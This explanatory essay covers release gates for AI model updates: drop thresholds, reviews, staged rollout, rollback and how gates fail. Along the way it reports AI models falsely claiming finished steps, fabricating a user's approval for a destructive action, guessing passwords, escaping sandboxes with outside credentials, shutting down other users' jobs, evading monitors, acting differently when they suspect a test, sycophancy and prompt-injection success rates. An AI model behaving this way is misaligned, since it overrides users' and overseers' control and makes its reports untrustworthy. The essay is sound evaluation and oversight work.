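*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a check for companies whose rented model may change without notice. The company writes a "production contract", a list of behaviours with measurable limits. It groups its test prompts by the risk they address and scores each group separately, so that gains in one can't hide losses in another. If any group misses its limit, the company reviews the new model before adopting it. For a coding assistant, the paper's example limits are that more than 95% of programs pass their tests, all outputs follow the required format and none break security rules.

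Chishti and colleagues tried this design on a small scale, entering 25 prompts by hand into the web versions of seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed stable between models, but structured data output often changed, which a total score could have hidden. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change, but with so few runs it could also have been chance.

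They call their thresholds "intuitive" and say that choosing them properly is an open problem. For example, with about eight prompts in a group and five runs of each, a model that gets the format right 99% of the time would break the 100% format rule in a third of all tests. Limits of 0% or 100% work best where any single failure deserves attention, as with security.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a stricter gate for a model with 4 billion parameters that trains on tasks it sets itself. A candidate has to beat the current model in a paired test at the 5% level. Its accuracy may fall by at most 5 points on the test set of any earlier release, and by at most 2 points on a frozen set of general tasks. A final check confirms that the model being served is the one that passed. Keeping the old test sets guards against forgetting, but losses of 1.5 points per release can still add up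 on frozen questions if a developer compares each candidate only with its predecessor and not with an anchor version.

### A specimen rule

This rule for the invented assistant combines a limit on the drop in points with a safeguard for small samples. If two versions disagree on 15% of shared prompts, as in the earlier paired example, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 1.2 points. An unchanged candidate would almost never trip the 5-point limit, and one that is truly 8 points worse would trip it about 99% of the time. The interval condition in step 3 matters only if the sample is much smaller than 1,000 prompts.

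1. The candidate, the version in use and the anchor all answer the same 1,000 prompts with a false premise and the same 4,000 without one. A single grader, which people have checked on all three versions, scores the replies.
2. The candidate goes to review if its correction rate is at least 5 points below that of either older version, or if it contradicts users needlessly at least twice as often as either.
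3. It also goes to review if the 90% interval for either drop in the correction rate reaches 8 points, if any result is missing, or if people confirm one fault from the written list of severe faults.
4. Every other measure triggers a review at a drop of 8 points.
5. The first released version is the anchor until a later one scores significantly higher and replaces it. The anchor never moves down.
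6. The developer fixes the measures, limits, grader and number of attempts before anyone sees the candidate's results, and withholds the candidate until any review is over.

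## Hold the review and decide on release

Suppose a candidate corrected 740 of the 1,000 false premises on the panel, while the version in use corrected 800. Under the specimen rule, this 6-point drop requires the developer to hold a review.

### Blocking gates and review gates

With a blocking gate, the number alone determines whether a candidate can be released. If the candidate fails, the developer has to build another. A review gate holds a failing candidate only until people have examined the result, and they may then release it.

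Blocking suits faults that are easy to recognise and never acceptable, such as revealing a customer's password. It takes no staff time, and nobody can dismiss the result in the week before a launch. But a blocking gate can also stop a release because of random variation in the measures. In the earlier example with 20 measures, it would have blocked about half of all unchanged candidates. It can also block a candidate that fixes a worse fault than the one it introduces, so users may have to keep the old version.

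A review gate avoids these problems only if the reviewers are willing to reject a release. A sensible policy is to block on a short list of severe faults and review everything else, though blocking and review overlap in practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. This rule is written as a block, but people still have to judge what counts as sufficient.

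### The review, step by step

The reviewers first measure the drop again on fresh prompts, because results that cross a limit tend to be exaggerated. On 1,000 shared prompts, a candidate that is truly 4 points worse crosses the 5-point limit about one time in five, and the observed drop in those cases averages 5.7 points. The fresh sample doesn't have this bias, so the reviewers should estimate the drop from it alone. They don't need a second sample for a severe fault.

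Next the reviewers look for faults in the measurement. People relabel sessions from both versions without knowing which version each came from. If the figures come from live traffic, the reviewers standardise the mix. In every case they compare the two configurations field by field. The errors can be mundane. For example, Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, had labelled some runs of Claude models "without thinking" when reasoning was on, because an API default had changed. Anthropic published corrected figures in September 2026.

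Then they read transcripts, starting with the prompts on which the versions disagree. If the two disagree on 15% of the panel, the candidate has lost 105 corrections and gained 45. Reading only the losses would miss what the candidate does better. They might find, for example, that in many of the lost cases the user cites a doctor and the candidate defers.

A breakdown by topic shows whether that pattern explains the drop:

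| Topic | Prompts | Version in use corrects | Candidate corrects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 300 | 180 (60%) | 130 (43%) | −50 |
| Everything else | 700 | 620 (89%) | 610 (87%) | −10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 740 (74%) | −60 |

Medicine accounts for five-sixths of the loss. With dozens of topics, one will always look bad by chance, so the medical drop needs to appear in the fresh sample too.

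A breakdown can also show that a bad result did not come from the new model. Anthropic tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In one set of coding tasks, 9.26% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5. But a cybersecurity safeguard had rerouted about 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so retraining Fable 5.1 would have done almost nothing to lower the rate. Users were still at risk, though a further safeguard cut the overall rate to 2.05%.

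The reviewers estimate the harm by multiplying the drop by the expected use. If the assistant will receive 100,000 false premises before it is next replaced, in the same mix as the panel, the candidate will leave about 6,000 more of them uncorrected, 5,000 of them medical. At the earlier values of $2 for an ordinary premise and $20 for a medical one, the loss is $102,000. If the same 6-point drop were entirely in ordinary premises, the loss would be $12,000.

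The reviewers can now recommend one of four outcomes:

- Release the candidate and accept the loss, if its gains elsewhere are worth more.
- Restrict it, for example by sending medical questions to the old version. That avoids most of the harm, but the fallback has faults of its own. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks slightly less aligned than the same model without them, because the older models answered some requests that it would have refused.
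- Repair it. A new line in the system prompt might be enough, but it creates a new version, which has to pass the gate on prompts that nobody used to write the fix.
- Withhold it, if the harm is severe and no restriction contains it, or if nobody can explain the drop.

Some fixes come too late for the candidate under review. While training Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards), Anthropic discovered that some computer-use exercises rewarded guessing passwords. In a later test with a login screen and no credentials, every production Claude model tried to get in on every task. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use exercises encouraged cheating or left room for it. It removed them from future training runs, but released Mythos 5.1 with the habit of guessing passwords.

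### Who decides, and what they write down

The person responsible for the launch date should not also decide whether the drop matters. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, specialists document their findings on catastrophic risk and collect internal comments, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Both arrangements separate advice from decision, but everyone involved is still part of the company that wants to release the model.

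A written record lets somebody check the decision later. For the invented assistant it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | 5-point drop, fixed on 3 October 2026 |
| First result | 80% to 74% |
| Fresh sample | 5.5-point drop |
| Faults ruled out | Grader relabelled on both versions, configurations compared |
| Cause | Defers to users who cite a doctor |
| Decision | Restrict: the old version keeps medical questions |
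| Decided by | A named person outside the launch team |
| Dissent | One reviewer wanted to withhold |
| Prediction | Live rate outside medicine falls by less than 3 points |
| Date of check | 30 days after release |

An override is a release that breaks the rule or goes against the reviewers' recommendation. Some overrides will be legitimate, such as an urgent security fix. The record should name the person who authorised it, the reason, the risk they accepted and the date the permission expires. It should also contain a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, such as "the live rate will stay above 77%", rather than just an untestable statement like "We judged the risk acceptable".

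Predictions also let the developer check overrides as a group. Suppose managers authorise ten overrides, each time 90% confident that the live rate will hold, and it fails to hold in four. If their confidence were justified and the cases were independent, the chance of four or more failures would be about 1.3%. The managers are overconfident, so the developer should make overrides harder to get.

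A tester who thinks something is wrong should also be able to start a review, even if every rate passes. Otherwise a team can overrule testers' doubts because the numbers are good, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the Mythos 5.1 alignment assessment and access to many internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos 5 described the draft as accurate but listed omissions, including two observations similar to a reported sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to describe those two, and considered them less serious. This kind of check takes little effort and can find gaps between private discussion and public text, but it isn't independent, because Mythos 5 had served as investigator and judge in the audit it was reviewing.

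Outside assessors are a stronger check. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

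### The 24-hour window before Mythos Preview

Anthropic previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose capabilities had jumped, it added a 24-hour testing period before internal use. During that time, only a small testing group had access, and the model could not work as an agent in the company's internal tools.

A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including the behavioural audit, a replay of a week of real coding prompts, tests for deliberate underperformance, and attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no coherent misaligned goals, but the model sometimes falsely reported completing steps and was better than its predecessor at hiding side tasks from a monitor. The team still recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed its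 combined recommendation before lifting the block. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

The worst behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. One early version was asked to stop a single evaluation job and shut down similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Others searched the memory of running programs for credentials. Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

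It gives several reasons for the miss. The automated investigator can't easily simulate very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are rare. Only a few people had access, which limited the variety of situations, and the short deadline focused attention on the most blatant failures. The review would have missed some behaviours because of their rarity alone. Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and even at exactly that rate, reviewers would need about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

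Anthropic still considers the window worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals and more tests inside real agent software. It is better to treat such a window as a check for gross faults and expect to find the rest during monitored use. Anthropic monitored the model in use for six weeks before announcing it, and then gave access only to selected partners. It restricted access mainly because of the model's hacking ability, though its scaling policy did not require this.

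### Mythos 5.1: a slight regression, and a release

In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 despite the slight regression against Opus 5. The regression was concentrated in a few measures. Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests, more readily believed users who claimed an authorisation it could not verify, and was slightly more willing to bypass a required human approval. But it ignored explicit constraints and falsely claimed to have finished work less often than earlier models.

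Anthropic's update on alignment risk comes closest to giving a reason for the release. Anthropic argues that none of the findings implies more risk than Mythos 5, previously its most capable model, so the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains "low". The baseline for comparison has changed without comment from Opus 5 to Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 is an improvement on Mythos 5.

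That choice is defensible if the question is whether the release adds to the catastrophic risk the company already accepts. For a customer switching from Opus 5, the audit's comparison is the relevant one. The choice also means that a better-behaved model does not raise the standard for the next. Under the specimen rule, Opus 5 could have become the new anchor, and Anthropic would have had to justify any drop from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 that exceeded the limit. It is unclear whether this regression would have exceeded it, because Anthropic calls the regression slight and does not refer to a drop threshold in its argument.

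Anthropic also judged the model together with its safeguards. In LinuxArena, a test of hidden side tasks, Mythos 5.1 evaded the monitor in 22% of attempts with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview evaded its monitor in 15% of attempts in both settings, but that was the weaker monitor used when it was released. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight. It acknowledged that its evidence was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 less.

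The next release, Mythos 5.2 in November, appears less likely to reach outside its sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

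But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a related measure based on the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, so some of the improvement could come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. One way to check is to repeat the comparison without the tasks where either model voiced suspicion, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor.

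### From thresholds to an overall judgement

Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, required the company to decide yes or no whether a model needed the protections of a given "AI Safety Level". Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, keeps capability thresholds and still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed them. But the new version puts more weight on an overall assessment of capabilities, threats and safeguards, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports covering all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must publish how that model changes the last report's assessment.

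Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests why yes-or-no tests had become hard to use. The model scored near the maximum on many of the most objective tests, which left trends and staff impressions as evidence. The wording of thresholds was also a problem. One threshold concerned "significant help" to people developing new biological weapons, and Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading many models already gave such help, just by making people more productive. Once strong safeguards are in place, knowing that a model has crossed a threshold is also less useful for judging the remaining risk.

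In an overall judgement, reviewers can also weigh evidence that no threshold was designed to cover. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after its models broke into outside systems during security tests. It did so even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

When a release decision rests on judgement, outsiders find it harder to predict the decision or to show that it was wrong. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without harmlessness training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was saturated and its targets were simulated people. These objections are reasonable, and the released model refuses such tasks, but if a high score doesn't count because the test is saturated,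 no result on that test could have shown that the model had reached the higher tier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes another such judgement, Anthropic's conclusion in November about automated research.

A developer can keep much of the benefit of both approaches by stating beforehand which results would change its mind. In one such case, Anthropic has said it expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85% on CoBench, a test built from real engineering problems at the company. The score alone doesn't settle whether a model could replace the staff, but if a model reached 85% and Anthropic still concluded that it couldn't, Anthropic would have to explain why.

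### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. The review before internal deployment matters because, according to the Chinese technology site IThome, staff can then connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. A review held only before public release would come after the risks from this access had begun.

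The evidence for these reviews is meant to come from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. A safety case suits a review gate because reviewers can challenge each step of the argument. But it can become a persuasive document written by people who want approval, so it needs a section on what would prove it wrong.

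OpenAI has also moved towards judgement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company called its original Preparedness Framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Its requirements now vary with the level of risk.

### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

Approval need not mean giving the candidate to everyone at once. Suppose the assistant handles a million sessions a week, and the developer gives a repaired candidate first to a random 1% of users, then to 10%, then to all. If the candidate has a severe fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, these are the chances of seeing it:

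| Share of users, for one week | Sessions | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Finding no problems in the first week is therefore almost no evidence about a fault this rare, but that stage does limit the harm from common faults. The length of each stage should depend on what the developer needs to detect. If 30% of false premises are in medical questions, detecting a 5-percentage-point fall in how often the model corrects them takes about 750 such questions, or 50,000 sessions with the candidate. That many are needed even if a much larger group is still on the old version. At 1% of traffic, collecting them would take five weeks.

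Anthropic limits access according to how much it trusts the user and what the request is about. Vetted organisations get Mythos, while the public gets Fable, which routes many cybersecurity and biology requests to older models. The company can loosen this restriction as its safeguards improve. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

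Monitoring after release should use the same graders as the review, so that people can check the predictions in the record. It should also cover actions that the tracked rates don't measure. In one internal session, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean nearly 100 in every million.

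The developer should write down the conditions for rollback before the first user gets the candidate. For the assistant, these could be one confirmed severe fault, an alarm on the cumulative-sum chart, or a medical correction rate at least 5 points below that of users still on the old version, once each group has 750 cases. The person on duty should be able to roll back alone and immediately, but returning to the candidate should require a new review, because a needless rollback usually does less harm than a delayed one.

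Rollback works only if the old version is still running or can restart quickly, so the developer should rehearse it. OpenAI has built a related control for research, which can stop further model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IThome. The control is part of the systems that run the models, so each research job does not need its own off switch. Neither a stop nor a rollback can restore deleted files or recall emails an agent has already sent, so candidates that can take such actions need smaller first release stages and stricter limits on their tools.

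## Know how threshold gates fail

A rollback limits the damage from a bad release, but only after the gate has failed. Most gate failures leave evidence in the session log or in the test and review records, which people can find if they know where to look.

### A behaviour nobody measured

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how the update came to be released.

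The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The offline tests, which use stored prompts before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version and seemed to like it. But that test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that came partly from training on such ratings. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no pre-release test tracked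 sycophancy, so there was no sycophancy rate to compare with a release threshold.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good numbers and launched it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

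A fault like this appears in the A/B test transcripts but not in any label. The best remedy is to have people or a model read replies from both versions side by side and describe any difference, without a checklist. OpenAI's later deployment simulation includes a similar audit. OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It added sycophancy tests and planned an early-testing phase for volunteers.

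It is still unclear how much weight to give a tester's hunch. If five testers each have an independent 10% chance of finding a good version odd, at least one of them will object to about 41% of good versions. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that odd-feeling models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. Developers could ask testers to write down their doubts before seeing any scores, then check after release whose doubts were justified.

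### A setting that hides the change

A gate can measure the right behaviour under the wrong setting. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B, which Kaplan trained on partly harmful medical advice, show how much that can matter. The changes in self-interest score are in points, relative to the same model trained only on correct answers:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
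| Self-interest score, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest score, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At 75% harmful data, the 1.2-point drop with reasoning on is within the noise, but the same weights score 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. A developer who applied the 5-point rule only with reasoning on would have passed that model.

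A little reasoning is enough to hide the change. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it finished, shrank the drop at 75% from about 21 points to 5. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. Nobody has yet tested which explanation is right, or whether larger models behave the same way.

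The reasoning-setting field in the log shows such a change only if someone splits the rate by setting. If 5% of the invented assistant's sessions run with reasoning off, a 30-point fall in those sessions lowers the overall rate by 1.5 points. The remedy is to run the panel at every setting available to users and gate on the worst result.

Testing every combination of settings creates more chances for a false alarm. Three reasoning levels, four system prompts and two sets of tools make 24 combinations, and each can trigger one. Testing one combination and adjusting for the rest won't work either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the software around a model made some models more resistant to sycophancy and others less. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, no setting will reveal how it behaves otherwise.

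### Training towards the measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

This can happen to a release gate without anyone cheating. Suppose the assistant fails its gate, so the team adds training examples in which it corrects false premises, and all of them happen to begin with "Actually". The next candidate begins many replies that way, and the grader counts them as corrections even when the rest of the reply accepts the premise. The measured correction rate rises from 74% to 82%, but people who read the sessions find a true rate of 75%.

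*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out when pushing on a measure stops helping. Its starting point is that

score = true quality + discrepancy

A developer who selects for very high scores will get versions with high quality, a large discrepancy between score and true quality, or both. Selecting harder still helps if extreme quality is more common than extreme discrepancy. If extreme discrepancies are more common, they account for more and more of the top scores, until further selection is useless or, in the worst case, lowers true quality. Pushing a correction rate that is already near 100% is risky, because there is little room for real improvement and many ways to fool a grader.

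*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four forms of the problem from an earlier taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. For the invented assistant they might look like this:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The candidate with the best score is partly the luckiest |
| Extremal | Pushed to 99%, the assistant starts contradicting users who are right |
| Causal | Longer replies used to contain more corrections, so the team trains for length, and corrections don't increase |
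| Adversarial | The model learns which phrases the grader counts |

Recent evidence is strong for capability tests but thinner for behaviour. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model until a diagnostic score, designed to catch answers that only look competent, reached about 0.99 on 84 held-out examples, yet nearly all the answers were wrong. The score was slightly negatively related to correctness even before training, so it was never a good measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from Chatbot Arena. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

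*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 familiar coding tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, so Kimi's written output is better evidence of leakage. When the researchers asked it to list the instructions for a task that called for a piece of four-part harmony, it gave four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but that aren't in the instructions. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 14.3% of them, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor.

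The same study found that the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and their reference solutions. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items across 20 benchmarks, its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models. That correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

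In a behaviour log, the signs are a widening gap between scores on old and new panel items, or between the grader's judgements and people's. The best remedy is to keep some measures out of training. Anthropic describes three layers for Claude Mythos Preview. It does not train or tune against its audits and monitoring. When they reveal a problem, it builds a separate, simple test to try out fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source, which resembles neither the test nor the audits and monitoring.

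Anthropic concedes that its audits still influence training indirectly, because it acts on what they find. The invented assistant's developer would have the same problem. Reviewers have to read panel transcripts to explain a drop, but everything they tell the training team makes the panel less held out. Replacing the items they discussed helps, but requires another overlap run.

### Testing until something passes

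With 400 fresh sessions from each version, a candidate that is truly 8 points worse passes the 5-point rule 16% of the time. If it fails, someone may suggest rerunning the test.

| Fresh tests | At least one passes | The pooled result passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | Under 0.1% |

The last two columns use the same sessions. More testing helps a developer who counts every result and misleads one who keeps the best.

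Drug manufacturers call this problem "testing into compliance". BioPharm International, a trade magazine, describes firms that retested a batch until one sample fell within the limits, then accepted the batch on that result. The practice was a central issue in a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls the practice unscientific. Under the guidance, firms should set the maximum number of retests in advance, keep to it whatever the results, and consider every result in the release decision. A failing result stands unless an investigation finds a laboratory error that explains it.

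A batch that fails a test may still be released. In one FDA example, the minimum is 90% and a batch scores 89.5%, then between 98.8% and 99.1% on seven retests. The firm's quality unit may release it if a full investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or in production. But the FDA also warns against using an average to hide a failure. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes, although the retests tend to confirm the first result. A developer who plans to pool samples should therefore say so beforehand and also show each sample's result.

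Singh and colleagues found similar selection on Chatbot Arena, where some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With 27 identical copies, the best would on average score about 20 points too high. Cohere, which led the study, competes on the same leaderboard, but that doesn't affect this calculation. Trying many variants is reasonable as long as the chosen one gets a fresh test.

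Repeated tests are easy to spot if the log includes test sessions. For example, a candidate's fingerprint might appear in six panel runs when the release record lists only one. But changing even a comma in the system prompt creates a new fingerprint, so the developer should count attempts per release rather than per fingerprint. Deciding when a repaired candidate is different enough to justify a new set of attempts still takes judgement.

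### Limits that move and results that crowd them

A deadline or a competitor can pressure a company to loosen the limit itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to call for the company to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to ensure their safety. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the February 2026 version removed this provision and replaced hard commitments with public goals. Anthropic said the old policy could hinder its ability to compete. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* said the company had always expected to revise the policy rapidly.

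Anthropic announced this change and gave reasons, and neither article mentions a model that had just failed the old rule. The change still shows how weak a voluntary limit is once keeping it becomes a burden.

For an ordinary release, the warning sign is a change to the rule dated after the candidate's first result. The best remedy is to apply any new limit only from the next candidate onwards, and to record whether those candidates would have passed under the old one. A company can still rewrite its own rules. Drug makers have less freedom, because the specification for an approved drug is in its application to the FDA, and federal regulations require them to reject finished products that don't meet it.

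People who can't move the 5-point limit may change the result instead, for example by removing disputed prompts until a 5.2-point drop becomes 4.8. A chart of past results would then show a cluster just inside the limit. Suppose 12 past drops were between 4 and 6 points, and 10 of them were below 5. If drops were equally likely to fall on either side of 5, the chance of 10 or more falling below it would be 2%. But for unchanged candidates with 400 sessions per version, drops of 4 to 5 points are nearly twice as common as drops of 5 to 6, which raises that chance to 15%. The cluster is therefore a reason to check how those results came about, but not proof that anyone manipulated them.

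The FDA advises caution over low results that are still within the limits. A developer could similarly have someone outside the team rerun a random selection of results that only just pass. If every drop above 4 points were rerun instead, results might start to cluster at 3.9. Several 4-point drops in a row, even if honestly measured, still add up to a gradual decline.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose one candidate in five is truly 8 points worse and the rest are unchanged. The 5-point rule with 400 sessions passes 16% of the bad candidates and 96% of the good ones, so only 4% of those that pass are bad. Passing is therefore good evidence about how a candidate handles false premises, but almost no evidence about whether it will leak a password.

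Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, cites VentureBeat surveys of companies that test AI before release. In the past year, roughly 42% to 52% of them had shipped an agent or feature that passed its tests and later failed in production. Failures after a pass are therefore common, but the surveys count companies rather than releases, so the failure rate per release could be much lower. A company that ships ten features a year, each with a 5% chance of failing, has about a 40% chance of at least one failure.

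After each such failure, the developer can search the log for the behaviour and check whether any measure covered it. The release record should also list, next to the word "pass", the behaviours and settings the developer tested and the smallest drop the test could detect. This list will still omit any fault the developer didn't measure.

### Too many alarms

A gate that raises too many alarms can fail because people stop trusting them. In the earlier example with 20 measures and 400 sessions, 54% of unchanged candidates went to review. If one candidate in ten has an 8-point drop in one measure, then out of 100 candidates, about 49 unchanged ones and 9 with a real drop go to review. Five reviews out of six find nothing, so reviewers may start to read less carefully. If they then dismiss half of the real cases, the gate catches 46% of bad candidates instead of 92%.

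The signs are shorter reviews, fewer transcripts opened, and the same explanation pasted into each review record. The FDA expects laboratory error to be relatively rare, and treats frequent errors as a sign of poor training, badly maintained instruments or careless work. By the same logic, if most reviews end with "measurement noise", the developer should repair the measurement. With 1,000 sessions per version, 100 candidates would produce about 5 false reviews and 9 real ones. The developer can also test the reviewers by occasionally giving them a version with a planted fault.

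More sessions can't solve the problem when bad candidates are very rare. If only one in 100 is bad, even the larger sample produces about five false reviews for each real one.

### A fault too rare to move a rate

If an agent wipes a user's files once in 100,000 sessions, its success rate falls by a thousandth of a percentage point. That is too small to trigger any threshold based on a drop in success rate, and a test of ordinary size can't rule out the failure even if every session passes.

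Risk can grow while the rate of misbehaviour falls. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model its best-aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If severe actions become half as common but each does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times as high, even though the trend chart shows an improvement.

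A severe fault may appear in only one session in the log. Monitoring, limits on the agent's tools and the written list of severe faults protect users better than any fault rate does. But the list contains only faults that somebody thought of, and tight limits make the agent less useful.

### When the gate blocks the better version

Suppose a candidate corrects false premises 6 percentage points less often than the current version, but invents a source in 1% of sessions, down from 2%. The assistant will handle 2 million sessions in the 20 weeks before its next replacement, and 100,000 of them will contain a false premise. If each failure costs users $2, the 6,000 additional uncorrected premises cost them $12,000, while the 20,000 fewer invented sources save them $40,000. The net saving is $28,000, so each week the candidate spends in review costs users $1,400.

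Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn GPT-4o update was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Nobody has shown that it was. Anthropic made a similar argument about the whole industry when it dropped its commitment to pause. It said the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, which is plausible but very hard to test.

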